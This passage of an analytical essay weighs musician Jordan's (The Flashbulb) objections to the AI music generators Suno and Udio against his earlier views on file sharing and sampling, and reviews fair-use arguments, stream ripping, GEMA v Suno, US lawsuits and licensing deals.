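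Even then, Jordan objected when companies sold his music without paying him. After Sublight closed, its catalog turned up on iTunes, and neither the label nor its artists got any of the money. Apple removed the music after a long exchange with the musicians' lawyers. A few years later, a musician called Inventor took Jordan's most popular track, added some bird sounds and sold it as a remix in nearly every digital store. *Artist Can't Get Pirated Music Off iTunes, Google and Microsoft Stores*, VintageTorrie's forum repost of a TorrentFreak report, says Jordan was suing Inventor but still didn't mind people downloading his work. So he distinguished between free sharing and commercial use long before Suno existed. The comparison with AI is limited, though, because Inventor sold Jordan's actual recording, while a generator usually produces something new.

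His 2010 interview is harder to reconcile with his present views. Surviving reader comments on a blog page, *why internet marketing* (2011), quote him attacking "the illusion created that information has a monetary value" and saying that everyone makes culture. An AI company could use both lines in its defense. He also defended file sharing in general, not just of his own albums. That includes a lot of music whose owners never agreed to it, so he can't have thought then that every copy needed the artist's consent.

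The two positions fit together better if his concern is commercial use. In 2010 he was worried about companies like Apple and Amazon controlling access to culture, and about poor people being priced out of it. A fan who downloads an album for free isn't selling it, while Suno and Udio charge for subscriptions. Some Creative Commons licenses make the same distinction, letting artists give everyone permission in advance to copy their work for noncommercial purposes. But on that principle Jordan would have little reason to object to a free generator made by volunteers, even if it imitated him by name. He may also have changed his mind about money. In 2010 he called it "pretty insignificant in the face of immortality", and he now complains about his royalties.

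Sampling raises a similar problem. Breakcore, the genre Jordan made his name in, relies heavily on the Amen break, a few seconds of drumming from a 1969 record that producers have mostly sampled without asking. One listener commenting on the 2008 album also recognized an excerpt from the film *Waking Life*, though Jordan may have had permission to use it. A musician from this tradition can't easily say that all unlicensed borrowing is wrong. He would do better to argue that taking one drum break differs from copying tens of millions of whole recordings to sell a substitute for them.

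Jordan's complaint about unequal enforcement has hardly changed. Around 2012 he said that music companies would "shove 1,000 attorneys down your throat if you share music", yet ignored him when he reported real theft. In November 2025 he told Marketplace that the AI industry had "gotten away with it", and that this disparity motivated him more than anything. Someone who thinks copyright is too strict can still object when it is enforced only against people without lawyers, and Jordan had recently lost his whole catalog over an accusation he disputed. But relaxing the rules for everyone would also end the disparity, so the complaint alone doesn't justify paying musicians. "Gotten away with it" was also too strong by then, because the AI company Anthropic had already agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books, and the labels had been suing Suno and Udio for more than a year.

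## How the companies and AI-music supporters answer

Suno, Udio and prominent supporters of AI music do not seem to have replied to Jordan by name. Both companies have had to answer the same accusation from record labels, composers' societies and other musicians, mostly in court.

### Learning and imitation

When Suno answered the labels' lawsuit in August 2024, Shulman wrote in a blog post that "learning is not infringing". He compared the company's model to a kid who listens to rock and then writes rock songs. Udio had compared its model to students who listen to music and study scores. It said that it wanted the building blocks of music, that nobody owns these, and that it had no interest in reproducing its training data.

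Comparing a model's training to a musician's learning is fair for most of what the model retains, since its parameters are far too small to hold all the songs. A musician needs nobody's permission to learn from Jordan's albums how breakcore works. But a student who saved millions of songs from YouTube would also have copied them. The law counts a file on a server as a copy, unlike a memory, so the companies still need a legal justification for the copying.

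The companies rely on the soundalike rule in section 114 of the US Copyright Act. Under this rule, a generated song that contains none of the original audio can't infringe the recording, however close the imitation. In a filing quoted in Complete Music Update's *Suno unveils upgrade developed with "music industry partners"* (2026), Suno argues that its copying is a "back-end technological process" on the way to "an ultimately non-infringing new product".

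State laws may protect a singer's voice where copyright doesn't. Bette Midler won a case in 1988 after Ford used an imitation of her singing in a car advertisement.

### The four fair-use factors

A US judge decides fair use by weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the copied work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the work's market. The labels UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music Entertainment say in their *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that none of these factors favors Suno.

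When weighing the purpose of the copying, the judge asks whether it was transformative, meaning that it served a new purpose. Suno's best precedent is a case that authors brought against Anthropic, in which Judge William Alsup found in June 2025 that training a language model on books was "quintessentially transformative". He wrote that the models learned from the books "to turn a hard corner and create something different", as Fortune (2026) quotes him. Suno's purpose is harder to call new. People use Anthropic's models for programming, letters and much else, but Suno makes only music, which paying users can release on the same services as the songs it learned from.

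The nature of the work favors the labels, because recorded music is creative, though this factor rarely decides a case. On the amount taken, Suno copied whole recordings, but it can argue that it had to, since a model couldn't learn from fragments how a song develops over several minutes. US courts have excused the copying of whole books, when Google made them searchable and showed the public only snippets. Suno's outputs are usually new songs, which helps its argument, but the near copies of "Johnny B. Goode" don't help.

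Market harm is the hardest factor for the companies. Few people are likely to play a generated near copy of a famous song instead of the original, so the labels need to show a broader kind of harm, such as the loss of the license fee that Suno didn't pay. Judges have been wary of this circular argument, since any copyright owner can say they lost the fee for whatever use they are suing over. That objection is weaker now that Suno pays some labels. Suno's product chief, Jack Brody, says it would be wrong to think of these partnerships as acquiring training data, according to Music Business Worldwide. He may be sincere, but the claim is also convenient while Suno argues in court that it needed no license.

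The labels also argue that generated songs will crowd out human-made ones, even when they copy no particular song. Lawyers call this market dilution, and Jordan's complaint about his streaming royalties is a version of it. Alsup rejected the argument, comparing it to complaining that schools teach children to write well. Days later, in a case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria thought dilution could often defeat fair use, though he ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had little evidence of dilution. Sony now uses the argument against Udio, according to Complete Music Update (2026).

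Dilution is easier to argue for music than for books because streaming services pay from a shared pool. The companies can reply that copyright was never meant to protect musicians from lawful competition, and that the soundalike rule permits even very close imitations. If a judge agrees, the labels lose their best argument on this factor.

### Stream ripping

The labels also object to how Suno got the music. YouTube hides the address of each audio file behind a frequently changing code called the rolling cipher, and programs such as YT-DLP get around the cipher to save the file. Suno admits using YT-DLP but denies that this was unlawful, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026).

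US law forbids bypassing a measure that controls access to a work, but not one that only prevents copying. Since anyone can play most YouTube videos for free, the companies can argue that YouTube's cipher only prevents copying. Judge F. Dennis Saylor, who is hearing the labels' case in Boston, called the stream-ripping claim "plausible" in August 2026 and allowed it. He also said the court would need to look more closely at how YouTube's measures and Suno's tools work, according to Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit* (2026). Suno objects that the labels can't bring the claim at all because the cipher isn't theirs.

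The circumvention claim would add little to the damages Suno could owe. The law allows up to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, so if Suno bypassed the cipher once for each of the 560 recordings in the labels' first suit, it would owe at most $1.4 million. The maximum for infringing the same recordings is $84 million.

The claim could do more damage to the fair-use defense. Alsup excused Anthropic's training but not its downloading of pirated books, and the $1.5 billion settlement followed. If Saylor takes a similar view, Suno could win the argument about training and still lose over how it got the recordings. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic used pirate libraries, while many of the recordings on YouTube are there with the labels' permission.

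### The users' case

Shulman told the podcast 20VC in January 2025 that most people don't enjoy most of the time they spend making music, because it takes so much practice to get good at an instrument or production software. Three months later, in the Poisonify video, Jordan said he still enjoyed making music all the time, though he may not have had Shulman in mind. Both could be right, since Jordan has been practicing for decades and Shulman was talking about people in general.

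AI-music users have a better argument than Shulman's remark suggests. Someone who writes lyrics but can't sing, play an instrument or pay for a studio can now hear those lyrics as a finished song within minutes. Suno gives users 10 songs a day for free, or 500 a month for $10, which is less than a session singer would charge for one song. If Shulman is right that most people make songs for their own enjoyment, most of these songs don't reduce anyone's streaming income.

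This is a good reason to have music generators, which Jordan isn't trying to abolish, but it justifies letting companies train them for free only if having to pay would have made them impossible. One of Suno's early investors came close to saying it would have. He said that if the company had started with label deals, "I probably wouldn't have invested in it", because it needed to make the product without those constraints. The labels quote this against Suno, but it also supports users' worry that a strict rule would have left them without any generators. Suno's version 6 suggests that a generator can now be trained with labels' permission, though the company built it with money and experience from earlier versions.

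Some supporters of AI music think the argument about training is a distraction. Jack Righteous' *AI Music and the Training Data Smokescreen* associates that argument especially with critics "aligned with legacy music institutions". The description fits Jordan poorly, since he runs his own label and spent years attacking the music industry's use of copyright.

A stronger version of the argument is that the law should judge a generator's songs and ignore its training data. A song that copies a melody would infringe, and anything else would be allowed, as it is for human musicians. Under the soundalike rule, however, the owners of sound recordings would have almost no claim, since a generator rarely reuses the original audio. Jordan could still protect his melodies, but much of what distinguishes his music as The Flashbulb is the drum programming and the sound, which composition copyright protects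 poorly. He also couldn't check the millions of generated songs that users never publish.

### GEMA v Suno

A Munich court was the first to decide whether Suno's training was lawful, and on 31 July 2026 it ruled largely against the company. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and music publishers in Germany, had sued over the compositions of six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young".

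Suno didn't dispute that it had trained on all six songs. GEMA's staff and lawyers gave Suno the title, lyrics and style of each song, but no melody. They entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 124 times for "Big in Japan", and between 4 and 14 times for each of the others, then submitted the clearest matches. Suno argued that the outputs resembled the songs because of this prompting and that its model holds only general patterns.

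Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment of 31 July 2026* rejects both points. A model given the same input always computes the same probabilities, and chance comes in only when the system chooses among them. The judges concluded that, because such simple prompts produced melodies so close to the originals, the melodies must be stored in the model's parameters. They compared this to an MP3, which also stores a song without every detail, and held that storing the songs this way was itself a form of copying.

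Since Suno had trained the model in the United States, the judges went through the four US factors themselves and rejected fair use. They distinguished the Anthropic and Meta cases because nobody there had shown outputs that closely resembled the books, as the law firm Bristows explains in Bristows' *GEMA v Suno*. On market harm, they noted that Suno had 2.21 million visitors in one month of 2024, so close copies would matter even if only one prompt in 176 produced one, according to PPC Land. (The true rate may well be higher, because GEMA says other attempts also infringed.)

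The judgment is of limited use to Jordan. It depends on the model having memorized the songs, which is much more likely for a German party hit than for a Flashbulb album. A US judge doesn't have to follow a German court's reading of US law, and Suno can appeal. The order also concerns versions 3.5 and 4, which Suno has since retired. Still, the company faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach and has to pay damages that the court hasn't set.

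### The US cases

In June, Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) predicted a US ruling on fair use that summer, but the parties in Boston were still waiting for one at the end of October. Judge Saylor had refused to let Universal and Sony add more than 60,000 recordings to their first suit against Suno, so they filed a second in September over 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). At the legal maximum of $150,000 per recording, Suno could owe about $9 billion. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that Suno wants the second suit paused until the court rules on fair use in the first. Suno also accuses the labels of misusing their copyrights to extend a monopoly over music.

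Sony sued Udio again in July over another 30,117 recordings, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again*. Suno also faces claims from the music publisher Round Hill and from composers' societies in Denmark and Canada. Chen (2026) reports in *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement* that owners of rights to Elvis Presley's and Eminem's songs sued Suno in November.

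Jordan's position is closest to that of the country musician Tony Justice, who filed proposed class actions against Suno and Udio in June 2025 on behalf of independent artists. Such a case could bring money to musicians who can't afford to sue. But US law generally allows fixed damages, without proof of actual loss, only for works registered before the infringement. The Anthropic settlement covers only registered books, and a similar settlement with Suno or Udio could leave out many self-released albums.

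Another class action raises the complaint behind Jordan's name test. Jason Isbell, David Lowery and two other artists sued Suno around the start of September for exploiting their names and likenesses, and 16 more musicians have joined, including The Chicks. The plaintiffs say that version 6 produces accordion-led folk-punk from the prompt "Franz Nicolay", and trombone salsa with his name in the lyrics from "Willie Colón". *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) reports Suno's reply that it converts artists' names into general descriptions of music.

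That reply would work well against a copyright claim, since a description of a style isn't a copy of a recording, but it is weaker here because Suno would still be using the name to work out what to sell. A day after the new plaintiffs joined, the judge denied Suno's motion to dismiss because their filing had replaced the complaint Suno wanted dismissed, and she doesn't seem to have decided whether the artists are right.

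### Whether licensing answers Jordan

In a sense, Suno meets Jordan's test of success, because it now pays to license some music. Suno settled with Warner in November 2025 and later signed deals with BMG and Believe. Udio settled with Universal and Warner.

The deals differ in what users may do. Udio persuaded Universal by promising to replace its general generator with a "walled garden", where users can remix songs by participating artists but can't download the results. Suno wants to offer this kind of remixing alongside ordinary generation, with monthly limits on downloads. Complete Music Update says this is probably why Universal is still suing Suno.

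Artists' choices also vary between deals. Warner said that its artists and songwriters would control the use of their names, likenesses, voices and compositions in new AI-generated music. It didn't list sound recordings, so a Warner singer may be able to refuse to have their voice imitated but not to have their recordings used for training. Believe's promise is closer to opt-in consent, stating that "artists who consent to participate will be compensated for their music". The announcements don't give rates, so outsiders can't tell whether the payments are fair. The American Federation of Musicians is suing Warner over its deal with Suno and Universal over its deal with Udio. The union says that the labels licensed recordings without paying or informing the musicians who played on them.

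Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reports that Suno used what it had learned from its older models about users' preferences in version 6. Universal and Sony say Suno found a roundabout way to train on unlicensed music, according to Campbell (2026), in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*. They may mean these preferences, since the songs that users chose between came from models trained on unlicensed recordings. Much of what the older models had learned in training could have passed into version 6 if Suno used the songs users preferred as training examples, but much less would have if it used them only to learn what listeners like.

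Retiring the older models doesn't pay the people whose music trained them, and users can keep earning money from songs those models made. An independent owner like Jordan gets nothing from the labels' settlements for that past use. He seems to have a choice about version 6, since Suno says it uses only licensed recordings. His distributor in 2024 was TuneCore, which Believe owns, and Axios reports that Suno is now adding music from participating TuneCore artists. If Jordan still uses TuneCore, he could probably join, but he would be accepting terms that Believe negotiated and working through TuneCore, which once took down his whole catalog.

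Musicians could also license their work collectively. In July 2026 GEMA launched PLAI, a dataset of about 178,000 sound files in more than 60 genres that AI companies can pay to train on. Suno has admitted to using tens of millions of recordings, so PLAI is less than 2% of that size. Many independent musicians would find it easier to join such a scheme than to negotiate with Suno on their own, although it too would pay only for future training.
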